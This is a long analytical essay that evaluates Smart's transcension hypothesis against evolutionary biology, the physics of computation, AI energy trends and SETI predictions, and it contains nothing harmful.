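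Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand spent tens of millions of years apart from the other continents, and none of them produced its own species of technological toolmaker. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has used this to argue that evolution doesn't generally move toward human-like intelligence. Three or four cases can't settle the matter, and another fifty million years might have changed the result. Still, they are evidence against the idea that any Earth-like environment with complex animals will soon produce engineers.

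Smart suggests testing such claims with the bacteria of the biologist Richard Lenski. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain of *E. coli* and let them evolve under identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster and their cells became larger, a clear case of convergence. But only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical present in all the flasks, and only after more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, only the later samples produced citrate eaters again. The ability depended on earlier mutations that the other populations apparently lacked.

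So some changes were repeatable, but one important innovation was not, even with the same genes and environment. The same starting point doesn't make every major step predictable, though the experiment doesn't show whether intelligence is one of the repeatable steps.

The evidence for convergence is better once a technological species exists. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, and writing appeared separately in at least Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 with little knowledge of similar work in Britain and America. He and his rivals used the same mathematics and telephone parts, so his invention was less independent than Mesoamerican writing. Still, it suggests that an industrial society with electricity is quite likely to build computers, and perhaps eventually AI. How likely a planet is to reach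 that stage is a separate question.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter tried to answer that question in 1983 from the timing of our arrival. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, we would expect to have arrived much earlier. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that Earth was a rare exception.

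His model assumes that intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each so improbable that its average waiting time is much longer than the time available. Candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and cells with nuclei. If there are n such steps, which must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time T is approximately

P ≈ (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ) Tⁿ / n!

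where each λ is the chance of a step per unit of time. On the few planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the average time left over at the end is T / (n + 1). For the Earth, T is about 5.5 billion years and about 1 billion is left, which gives n of roughly 4 or 5.

On this model, almost every planet like ours would stay at an early stage. Intelligence could still appear somewhere in every large universe, but it wouldn't be a normal stage in a planet's growth the way puberty is in a child's.

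Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the model in *Science Advances* in 2025, arguing that a step may look unique for reasons other than difficulty. Other lineages might have taken it and died out without a trace, or the first lineage to succeed might have occupied the niche and kept later ones from repeating the step. The timing could also depend on the environment. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air had too little. If the planet became suitable for creatures like us only recently, then we evolved roughly when conditions allowed, and the timing has little to do with the length of the Sun's life.

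The reassessment helps Smart by removing a reason to think that intelligence is extremely rare. But it doesn't establish that intelligence is common, since a step that happened once may still have been hard. If the schedule depends on how long oxygen takes to build up in a planet's air, planets with different oceans and rocks may follow very different schedules, or none. Mills and colleagues make the question easier to study. For example, signs that a second, now extinct lineage had also taken one of the supposedly hard steps would count against Carter's argument.

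### What would count against an evo devo universe

Smart acknowledges that his hypothesis is hard to falsify at present and hopes that better simulations will help. Part of the difficulty comes from his definitions. He writes that if life emerged on two similar planets, "by definition" the evolutionary aspects would almost always differ and the developmental aspects would match. No result could contradict this, because any feature that differed would count as evolutionary. The claim can be tested only if someone lists the developmental aspects before comparing the planets. Smart names some candidates, including eyes, nervous systems, grasping limbs and machine intelligence.

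The claim about ancestors would fail if black holes don't produce new universes. It would also fail if a theory fixed all the physical constants at their actual values, because universes then couldn't differ in ways that selection could act on, but physicists don't seem close to discovering either.

Other planets could provide evidence sooner. Astronomers can already study the atmospheres of some planets around other stars, and future telescopes may let them look for oxygen and other signs of life on planets like ours. Finding life on most long-lived, rocky planets with water would support the first of Smart's biological milestones, as would finding life on Mars with a chemistry unrelated to our own. If hundreds of such planets were lifeless after billions of years, it would be hard to call life a normal stage of development, and intelligence and AI would be rarer still. A fair test would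 require Smart to say beforehand which planets are similar enough to Earth to count and how many lifeless ones would change his mind.

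## The physical case for computing in ever smaller and denser systems

Smart also argues for transcension from the physics of computing, without relying on embryos or ancestral universes. Computers have become smaller, faster and more efficient since they were invented. Smart thinks that if this continues as far as physics allows, the best possible computer will resemble a black hole, an object so dense that not even light can escape it.

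### The growing locality of complexity

*The transcension hypothesis* starts with a pattern that Smart calls locality. He argues that the most complex things of each period occupy less space than those before them. Matter at first filled the whole universe. Then came galaxies, stars rich in heavy elements, life on single planets, human societies and cities. Self-aware machines, which Smart thinks may arrive soon, would at first take up only a small part of a city. His 2011 draft and 2018 revision describe this pattern in the same words, though he changed part of his argument about sending messages to other civilizations.

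STEM compression extends the pattern from space to time, energy and matter. Smart says each new leading system uses less of all four per computation and packs its computing more tightly. Nothing packs matter more tightly than a black hole, so the trend would lead to black holes if it continued indefinitely.

However, the trend toward smaller locations is partly inevitable, because once galaxies exist, anything new has to appear inside one, and anything that appears on a planet has to be smaller than the planet. Transcension depends on whether new things stay confined to small areas. The first cells may have lived around a single vent on the ocean floor, but their descendants cover the Earth. Smart accepts that life spread onto land and people over most of the globe, and he expects robots to colonize the solar system. He regards such expansions as brief and limited by the environment, but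 the listed examples don't show that the next expansion will be brief or limited.

Like the energy rate density of chips, the size of a system depends on what one counts as part of it. An AI chip fits in the palm of a hand, but the machines that print its finest circuits weigh well over a hundred tonnes each, and the chip needs a power grid.

### The Barrow and Kardashev scales

Astronomers usually rank imagined civilizations by the energy they use, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow suggested ranking them by the smallest things they can manipulate. In *Black Holes*, the philosopher Clément Vidal (2011) puts the two scales side by side.

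| Kardashev type | Power used | Barrow type | Smallest thing controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² watts | I | Objects about a meter across |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ watts, a star's output | II | Genes, 10⁻⁷ m |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ watts, a galaxy's output | III | Molecules, 10⁻⁹ m |
| | | IV | Atoms, 10⁻¹¹ m |
| | | V | Atomic nuclei, 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| | | VI | Elementary particles, 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| | | Omega | Space-time itself, 10⁻³⁵ m |

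Humanity is roughly at type I on Kardashev's original scale and at type IV on Barrow's. Kardashev extrapolated the growth in energy use and projected that humanity would reach type II in the year 5164 and type III in 7764. Smart expects civilizations to advance along Barrow's scale rather than Kardashev's.

But a civilization can work at ever smaller scales and still use more energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, points out that controlling very small things takes a lot of energy. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, needs a ring 27 kilometers long to study distances of about 10⁻¹⁹ meters. Vidal is sympathetic to Smart and argues that black holes attract intelligence, but he also notes that our civilization has become steadily more efficient while using more energy. He thinks efficiency restrains growth mainly where energy is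 scarce.

### The best possible one-kilogram computer

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what the laws of physics would allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram to do. Quantum mechanics limits its speed according to its energy:

operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all of a kilogram's mass counts as energy, then E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The formula contains no term for size, so a kilogram spread over a liter has the same maximum computing speed as a kilogram compressed into a black hole.

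Memory does depend on size. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on the information that a region of radius R can hold if it contains energy E:

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

For a fixed amount of energy, a computer's maximum memory falls as it gets smaller. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one liter could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's limit for that size. A black hole reaches the limit exactly, but a one-kilogram black hole would be only 3 × 10⁻²⁷ meters across and would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Compressing the computer that far would leave it with about one part in 560 trillion of its memory.

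Compressing the computer into a black hole speeds up communication between its parts. In the liter-sized computer, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. In the black hole, a signal can in effect travel between any two bits during a single operation. This helps with serial computations, in which each step needs the result of the one before, but much less with tasks that split into independent parts. AI involves both, since a model's multiplications can run in parallel but the model usually produces its words one after another.

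Smart is therefore right that compactness has an advantage, but it is narrower than "more computing", and gravity may reduce it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limits for the same kilogram about a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing.

Heat is a further obstacle. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat that depends on the absolute temperature T:

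E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid releasing this heat by working reversibly, without erasing anything. But real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that his liter-sized computer could tolerate at most one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to shed 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, roughly the output of the Sun, so he concludes that such a machine would have to run below its maximum speed.

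He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, more than 10²⁰ times as many per kilogram as today's AI servers. Engineers could therefore improve computers enormously without making them denser than a brick.

### Where 250 and 600 years come from

Smart expects civilizations to reach the physical limits of computing within a few centuries of inventing computers. Two calculations estimate how long this would take, and Lloyd's gives the shorter time. Computers in 2000 were about forty orders of magnitude slower than the limit he calculated for a one-kilogram computer. Closing that gap would take about 133 doublings, or some 250 years at the pace of Moore's law. But Lloyd describes Moore's law as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and calls the extrapolation "highly unlikely".

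The 600-year figure comes from Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation*, which shows that the accelerating expansion of space limits the energy any civilization can ever collect. They imagine self-copying machines that spread in all directions at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go farther than about seven billion light-years can never get a signal back. Everything within that distance would yield about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Reaching that number from a single bit takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months per doubling.

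Krauss and Starkman offer the 600-year figure as an upper limit on how long Moore's law could continue, not as a forecast. The limit is very generous, because machines could travel no more than 600 light-years in that time. The calculation doesn't involve compression and assumes the most expansive civilization that physics permits, so it is odd support for the idea that civilizations turn inward. With the mass of the Sun alone, the same calculation gives about 500 years. Steady doubling would use up almost any supply of resources within a few centuries, so these figures show at most that the doubling has to stop.

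### Why larger black holes are less dense

People usually think of black holes as extremely dense, but this is true only of the lighter ones. The radius of a black hole that doesn't rotate is proportional to its mass M:

R = 2GM / c²

Its volume, reckoned as that of an ordinary sphere, grows with the cube of the radius. Its mean density therefore falls with the square of the mass:

ρ = 3c⁶ / (32πG³M²)

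| Mass | Radius | Mean density (kg/m³) | Memory per kilogram (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| The Sun | 3 km | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁴⁶ |
| A billion Suns | 3 billion km | about 20 | 8 × 10⁵⁵ |

Becoming ever denser and moving toward a large black hole are opposite directions, although STEM compression equates them. A black hole of a billion solar masses is about fifty times less dense than water, yet it stores more information per kilogram than a small one. A civilization that wanted the most memory from its matter would therefore build something larger and less dense, while one that wanted the highest density would have to make tiny black holes.

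### Black holes as quantum memory

*Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (Dvali and Osmanov, 2023) argues in detail that advanced civilizations would compute with black holes. It starts from the result that no object of a given size can store more quantum information than a black hole. Other objects, which the paper calls saturons, work in a similar way, and physicists may be able to imitate them with clouds of cold atoms. But the paper shows that a saturon with as much memory as a black hole of the same size would collapse into one.

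Retrieving the information takes time because it emerges only in the faint radiation that black holes emit as they evaporate, which Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. This time grows with the cube of the mass, so a black hole ten times as heavy takes a thousand times as long. To get an answer in about a second, a civilization would need a black hole of about 1,200 tonnes, which would be far smaller than a proton. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect civilizations to use many tiny black holes and few large ones.

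This supports Smart's claim that black holes are important, but not his claim that civilizations withdraw. Making one 1,200-tonne black hole takes as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week. A civilization that used all of its star's output could make several thousand every second. Each would give off intense radiation, so these computers might be fairly conspicuous.

The engineering is entirely speculative. Making black holes this small would require particle collisions at energies far beyond those of any accelerator. Lloyd notes that computing with one would also require encoding a problem in the matter that forms it and decoding the answer from its radiation, which depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has. His one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and release the energy of a 20-megaton bomb.

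### Energy, slow clocks and merger

Smart claims that black holes have benefits besides computing, and the best supported is energy. Matter spiraling into a black hole can release between 6 and 42 percent of its mass as energy, depending on how fast the hole rotates, while fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent. Vidal also describes Roger Penrose's method of extracting energy from the rotation itself. Large black holes are also very cold. One with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, compared with 2.7 kelvin for empty space today, so a civilization that could dump its waste heat there would need about forty million times less energy to erase a bit. These are good reasons to live near a black hole, but they don't require anyone to enter it, and a civilization would still need matter to feed it.

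The next benefit is what Smart calls forward time travel. Clocks near a black hole run slow compared with clocks far away. At a fixed distance r from the center of one that doesn't rotate, the rate is

√(1 − R/r)

Clocks 1 percent beyond the edge of a black hole that doesn't rotate run at about one tenth of the normal rate. A civilization there would see ten years of outside history pass for each of its own, which might suit one that wanted to reach the distant future quickly. But it would be at a disadvantage against any competitor, since a rival with identical computers far from the hole would do ten times as much computing in the meantime. It would also have to fire engines constantly, because no stable orbit comes so close to the hole. In the closest stable orbit, clocks run at 71 percent of the normal rate. A civilization of software could reach the future using less energy by pausing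 its computers.

Smart's final proposed benefit, that civilizations in black holes would eventually merge and combine what they had learned, is the least supported. Astronomers have observed black hole mergers since 2015, but encounters between stars will eject a large fraction of a galaxy's stars over some 10¹⁹ years, and black holes would be ejected in the same way. The expansion of space will carry most other galaxies permanently out of reach much sooner, within roughly a hundred billion years. No known physics suggests that two bodies of knowledge would survive a merger in usable form.

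### Expanding, waiting or both

Lloyd's speed limit is proportional to energy and does not depend on a computer's size. A civilization that doubles the mass it controls can therefore double its computing, so one that wants as much computing as possible has a strong reason to expand. The 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules that Krauss and Starkman calculate are about 2 × 10²⁰ times the energy in the mass of the Sun.

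The best argument for staying compact is communication delay. A message would need about 326 million years to cross a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, so distant colonies add little if what matters is a single mind or a shared culture. Krauss and Starkman also find that beaming energy home allows about six times as much computing as using it where it is collected, because distant computers have only a limited time before they lose contact. But this favors a compact center with an enormous supply network, which combines Smart's picture with the outward expansion he rejects.

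Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković instead propose, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, that civilizations expand and then wait for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. By Landauer's formula, erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. The radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 kelvin to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin over the next 1.4 trillion years, so a joule saved until then could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could now. Used then, the mass of the Earth alone could in theory power more computing than burning the observable universe would today.

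Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting gains nothing under present conditions. They argue that a computer can erase errors using any system that is still orderly, such as two bodies at different temperatures, instead of dumping its disorder into the radiation of empty space. One bit of order erases one bit of error however warm the surroundings are. The universe is full of such systems, so waiting would help only after a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up the order in it.

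Bennett and colleagues make the stronger argument, though they warn that their model simplifies the far future and that even the late incentive to wait might disappear in a more realistic one. Their reply also strengthens the case for expansion, since the cooling of space gives a civilization an extra reason to gather even inert matter. Sandberg and colleagues agree that a civilization would expand before it sleeps, and estimate that one spreading at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 70,000 times as much mass as a single supercluster contains.

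### Energy use in present-day AI

AI offers a small test of whether efficiency replaces growth. The energy used per computation has fallen. Nvidia's published figures for its main AI accelerators give the following values for 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.

| Accelerator | Power | Energy per operation | Power per mm² of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 2.4 picojoules | 0.4 W |
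| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 1.3 picojoules | 0.5 W |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 0.7 picojoules | 0.9 W |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 0.44 picojoules | 0.6 W |

Energy per operation fell by a factor of about five in seven years, as STEM compression predicts, while the power each accelerator draws more than tripled. Power per square millimeter changed less regularly, rising until the H100 and then dropping because the B200 uses twice as much silicon. But engineers are packing accelerators more tightly together. A rack of four H100 servers draws about 40 kilowatts and a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators about 120, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced a 600-kilowatt rack for 2027.

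The B200 uses 0.44 picojoules per operation, about 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit at room temperature. An operation involves perhaps a thousand bits, so the real gap is closer to a factor of 150,000. At the pace of the last few years, conventional chips would close it in about fifty years, long before either of Smart's dates. Further gains in efficiency would then require reversible computing or much colder machines.

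Software has improved even faster. AI algorithms now have an equivalent of Moore's law, though *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal's book on intelligence and the cosmos, observed that algorithms had none at the time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours.

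Total energy use has nevertheless grown. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. Their use had been growing by about 12 percent a year, and the agency expected it to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Google's own data centers used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Individual sites are growing too. Meta announced a data center in Louisiana in December 2024 and said in 2025 that it planned to expand it to as much as five gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors.

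### Whether efficiency has replaced growth

Efficiency doesn't always lead to higher consumption. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centers grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose only about 6 percent. Better equipment and management offset almost all the extra energy that growth would have required, much as Smart would expect.

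The boom in AI ended that period. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the mechanism in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using for more purposes. Cheaper computation similarly makes larger AI models and new uses worth paying for, and so far companies have spent the savings, and much more, on additional computing. It is hard to estimate how much energy AI would use if chips hadn't improved, but much of the present industry would probably be unaffordable.

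Companies have also begun to plan data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with two test satellites planned for early 2027. It estimated that a solar panel in a suitable orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites, which it described as a first step toward a Kardashev type II civilization.

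These plans may fail, since launches are expensive and heat is hard to remove in a vacuum. A radiator at room temperature sheds only about 460 watts per square meter from each side, so a one-gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometer of radiators, along with several square kilometers of solar panels. Making the chips smaller doesn't reduce the area needed to collect sunlight and shed waste heat, so a civilization that wants to do more computing with its star's energy has to spread out.

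Smart could reply that this is one of the brief expansions he allows for, and that a few decades of one industry can't refute a claim about the next several centuries. But his hypothesis requires total resource use to fall eventually, and the trend he cites is in use per computation. During the AI boom, use per computation has fallen while total use has risen. His case would be much stronger if AI's total electricity and land use peaked and then declined for several decades while its capabilities kept growing, and if no energy shortage had forced the decline.

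## What astronomers should see if advanced civilizations withdraw

If civilizations usually withdraw into black holes, many in our galaxy may have done so long ago, and astronomers might find traces of them. Smart makes several predictions for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Most are about young civilizations going quiet or planets vanishing, and one is about a very unusual kind of black hole.

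### Radio signals that stop

A young technological civilization leaks radio waves from its radars, broadcasts and telephones. Smart expects the leakage to end soon after machine intelligence arrives. In his chapter in Dick and Lupisella's book, he calls the civilizations that fall silent "radio fossils". *The transcension hypothesis* says this should happen "without exception", so a single civilization that kept leaking for a million years would refute it.

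A signal that stopped would be weaker evidence, because civilizations can go quiet for ordinary reasons. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb told Universe Today, an astronomy news site, that people have moved much of their communication to cable and optical fiber and no longer use the powerful radars that watched for missiles during the Cold War. A civilization might also destroy itself. Smart expects the planet and its atmosphere to disappear from view later. Neither a switch to cable nor a war would explain that, so astronomers would have to keep watching after the radio signal stopped.

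Astronomers have not yet confirmed any signals leaking from another civilization that they could watch. Sofia Sheikh and colleagues calculated in 2025 how far away today's instruments could detect a civilization like ours. The beam of the Arecibo radar, which operated until 2020, would be detectable from about 12,000 light-years away if it pointed at the receiver. Ordinary mobile-phone signals would be detectable from only about four light-years away.

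*Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (Carmona, 2026) notes that the Breakthrough Listen project searched 97 nearby galaxies and reported in early 2024 that it had found nothing compelling. Even from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, the Arecibo radar would appear more than 40,000 times fainter than from 12,000 light-years away. The search could therefore have found only far more powerful transmitters, which Smart doesn't expect mature civilizations to build.

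### How many signals there should be

Smart estimates that our galaxy contains 20 to 20,000 detectable leakage signals. The number at any moment depends on how many civilizations have arisen (C), how long each one leaks (L) and the length of the period in which they arose (T):

N = C × L / T

He allows for 2 million to 2 billion civilizations and 200 years of leakage. These values give his result only if all the civilizations arose within about 20 million years. If they arose over 2 billion years, there would be one hundredth as many signals.

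| Civilizations | Period in which they arose | Signals at any moment | Signals that stop each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 million years | 20 | 0.1 |
| 2 billion | 20 million years | 20,000 | 100 |
| 2 million | 2 billion years | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 2 billion | 2 billion years | 200 | 1 |

The shorter period is hard to justify. Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2001 that three quarters of Earth-like planets are older than the Earth, by an average of 1.8 billion years. Even if all the planets had formed together, they would have to develop at almost exactly the same pace. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce radio, and 20 million years is 0.4 percent of that. If children reached puberty at the age of 12 with the same precision, they would all do so within about three weeks of one another, whereas even identical twins can differ by months.

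The number of civilizations is no more certain. Smart's earlier chapter used a range of one to a million per galaxy and leaned toward the high end. A million civilizations spread over 2 billion years would give 0.1 signals. Other estimates vary just as widely. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, mentions 1,000 to 100 million from a 1961 meeting, about 30 from a recent paper, and its own author's guess of 1 to 10. Those figures count civilizations that exist at the same time, so they can't simply replace C in the formula.

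The detectable phase may also be shorter than 200 years. In a model by the astronomer Michael Garrett, which *SETI & Technosignatures* summarizes, accelerating technology shortens it to decades. If civilizations leaked signals for 50 years instead of 200, there would be a quarter as many signals at any moment. The civilizations in Garrett's model continue to exist in forms we can't recognize, and the model doesn't depend on black holes.

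The signals would be difficult to find even on Smart's highest estimate. If 20,000 of them were spread evenly through the galaxy's disk, the nearest would typically be around 400 light-years away, a hundred times farther than we could detect mobile phones like ours. With 200 signals, the nearest would be about 3,000 light-years away. The lack of detections so far is therefore compatible with every row of the table.

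### Missing planets toward the center of the galaxy

Smart also predicts a "galactic transcension zone" in the inner part of the ring where the galaxy is most suitable for life. Civilizations there have had longer to develop and withdraw, so he expects fewer planets there to show signs of life. The edge of the zone would move outward over time, and he suggests that it may be within about 600 light-years.

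To test this, astronomers would have to look for life on many planets on both sides of the edge. The James Webb Space Telescope can study the atmospheres of a few rocky planets, mostly around small red stars, and has not confirmed life on any. NASA hopes to launch its Habitable Worlds Observatory in the 2040s and examine about 25 potentially habitable planets, all of them much closer than 600 light-years.

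Astronomers probably wouldn't find a sharp edge. Older stars near the Sun typically drift about 3,000 light-years inward and outward as they circle the galaxy, and each swing takes about 170 million years. This would mix stars from inside and outside the zone, so at best astronomers would see life thin out gradually over thousands of light-years.

Counting planets without checking them for life would be easier but not much use. Two billion civilizations among a hundred billion stars would remove a planet from at most 2 percent of them. Astronomers would not notice the loss, because estimates of how many Sun-like stars have an Earth-sized planet at a suitable distance differ by more than a factor of two.

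A real shortage of living planets toward the galaxy's center could also have other causes, such as more frequent exploding stars. Comparing old and young stars at the same distance from the center would be a better test. If Smart is right, life should become scarcer around the oldest suitable stars, whereas the danger from explosions depends mostly on location.

### Planets that tug but do not transit

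Astronomers find many planets by their transits, the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. They find others by the way a planet's gravity tugs the star back and forth. If a civilization turned Earth into a black hole, the black hole would be less than two centimeters across and block practically no light, but it would tug on the Sun exactly as Earth did. Smart therefore proposes looking for planets that stop transiting but still tug on their stars.

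A planet that tugs without transiting is nothing unusual, because we see transits only if the orbit is almost exactly edge-on. For a planet like the Earth, the chance of this is the star's radius divided by the size of the orbit:

696,000 km / 150 million km ≈ 0.5 percent

About 199 of every 200 such planets would therefore never transit from our point of view. Even in systems where other planets transit, a tilted orbit is enough to keep one from transiting. This would explain why one planet of the star HD 3167 doesn't transit, although it orbits between two that do. That planet circles the star in 8.5 days and is far too hot for life as we know it.

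Transits can also stop naturally. The planet Kepler-413b orbits a pair of stars, and its transits disappeared for about 800 days and then came back because its orbit wobbles.

Convincing evidence would be an Earth-like planet whose regular transits ended suddenly while its gravitational pull on its star continued. A wobbling orbit could also end the transits, but they would shorten first as the planet's path shifted toward the edge of the star's disk. NASA's TESS telescope detects transits, as Europe's PLATO will, and spectrographs such as ESPRESSO in Chile measure the star's motion caused by a planet's pull. This motion is hard to measure for an Earth-like planet because the Earth moves the Sun by only 9 centimeters per second, and gas on the Sun's surface moves much faster.

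Astronomers would also see this event extremely rarely. Suppose that 100 civilizations withdraw each year, the highest rate in the table, and that a telescope watches 200,000 of the galaxy's hundred billion stars. If each planet has a 0.5 percent chance of transiting its star, the telescope would see a planet vanish about once every million years, so seeing none in a few decades would not be evidence for or against withdrawal.

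### Black holes as light as a planet

Smart's most distinctive prediction concerns X-ray binaries, in which gas from a star falls into a compact companion and becomes hot enough to emit X-rays. He suggests looking for a Sun-like star about 1,000 times heavier than its black hole, which would make the black hole about as massive as Jupiter. The known systems are very different. In V404 Cygni, for example, the black hole has about nine times the Sun's mass and the star is lighter than the Sun.

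No process known to astronomers would let a dying star leave such a light black hole. The main natural explanation would be a black hole left over from the early universe, but nobody has confirmed one of those either. Smart's binary would be a major discovery and fairly good evidence for his hypothesis, especially if astronomers found several around old stars with signs of former planets.

Failing to find such a black hole is much weaker evidence than finding one, because it could be very faint. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a black hole of Jupiter's mass would capture only about 30 grams of solar wind per second. If a tenth of that mass became energy, the output would be around 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, hundreds of thousands of times less than the Sun emits in X-rays. An X-ray telescope would probably detect the black hole only if it captured far more gas.

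Microlensing can reveal black holes that emit nothing, because the gravity of a passing object bends a distant star's light and briefly makes the star look brighter. Using twenty years of observations, Przemek Mróz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that objects in a mass range that includes Jupiter's make up at most 1 percent of the dark matter around our galaxy. That limit still allows trillions of Jupiter-mass black holes, thousands of times as many as Smart's highest estimate of civilizations.

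Microlensing could also test an idea from Smart's earlier chapter, that very compact civilizations might travel to the galactic center to merge, "like salmon swimming home". Smart considers this less likely than that they would wait for galaxies to bring them together. In 2022 astronomers used microlensing to identify a lone black hole of about seven solar masses, but an exploded star explains it well enough.

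### One expanding civilization

Transcension can explain the silence only if it applies to practically every civilization, because one that expanded could fill the galaxy. The astronomer Michael Hart made this point in 1975, starting from what he called Fact A, that there are no aliens on Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports the astronomer Jason Wright's calculation that probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could spread to every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years.

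Faster ships would need far less time. In a simulation described by Centauri Dreams (2012), a civilization whose ships travel at up to 1 percent of the speed of light fills the galaxy in less than 50 million years. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, writes that if probes can copy themselves, they should have reached us millions of years ago, and later civilizations should keep sending more.

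The Fermi paradox extends beyond our galaxy. In a mailing-list discussion of papers on the subject, Finney (2002) pointed out that the thousands of galaxies in and around the Virgo Cluster are within about 60 million light-years. That is close enough, given the age of the universe, that an expanding civilization from any of them could have reached us by now.

If the galaxy has C civilizations and each has a chance p of expanding instead of withdrawing, the expected number of expanders is C × p. The larger C is, the more uniformly civilizations must withdraw to keep this number below one. On Smart's low estimate of C, p must be less than one in 2 million, and on his high estimate, less than one in 2 billion.

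Smart replies that expanders are developmental failures, which are very rare late in an organism's life cycle. But development in organisms fails far too often for this comparison to explain an absence of expanders. Smart compares the rise of AI to puberty, and inherited hormone disorders that prevent puberty affect at least one person in 50,000. At that rate, 2 million civilizations would include about 40 expanders, and 2 billion would include 40,000.

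A person who never reaches puberty also doesn't spread through the population the way an expanding civilization would spread through the galaxy. Cancer is a closer comparison, because one cell among some 30 trillion starts to multiply without restraint and its descendants can kill the body. *The transcension hypothesis* allows for some engineering by immature civilizations in small parts of a few galaxies, but it needs a reason why these projects always stay small.

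### Whether contact would be unethical

Advanced civilizations may stay silent for ethical reasons. Smart argues that sending a message to recipients who can't reply makes them more like the sender. Civilizations that had all received the same messages would have less to learn from one another if they eventually merged. In his chapter for Dick and Lupisella, he predicts that every advanced civilization will discover and obey a "No-Broadcasting Directive", and that information theory will one day be used to prove that broadcasting always reduces diversity.

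Human experience doesn't support such a general rule. Medieval scholars couldn't ask Aristotle questions, but his books set off centuries of argument and several new schools of thought. Contact between societies has also destroyed many languages and customs, so Smart's worry is reasonable. The effect seems to depend on what the message contains and how much power the sender has over the recipients.

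The rule also wouldn't stop a civilization from settling lifeless planets or collecting energy from stars without life. Smart could answer that others would see such projects and learn from them, which amounts to a broadcast. But then every civilization would have to discover and accept the rule before it could build anything visible or launch probes. The only civilization we know of has already sent messages, including one from Arecibo to a distant star cluster in 1974.

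The rule would also be hard to enforce. Smart expects societies of intelligent machines to police their own deviants, but he also says that distance and rapid withdrawal severely limit conversation between civilizations. Leitl, in the same mailing-list discussion as Finney, objected that quiet aliens who use little power contradict what we know about markets, game theory and evolution. The only exception he saw was a "singleton", a single authority that controls everyone. To police a galaxy, such an authority would need agents or probes throughout it, so it would have to expand first.

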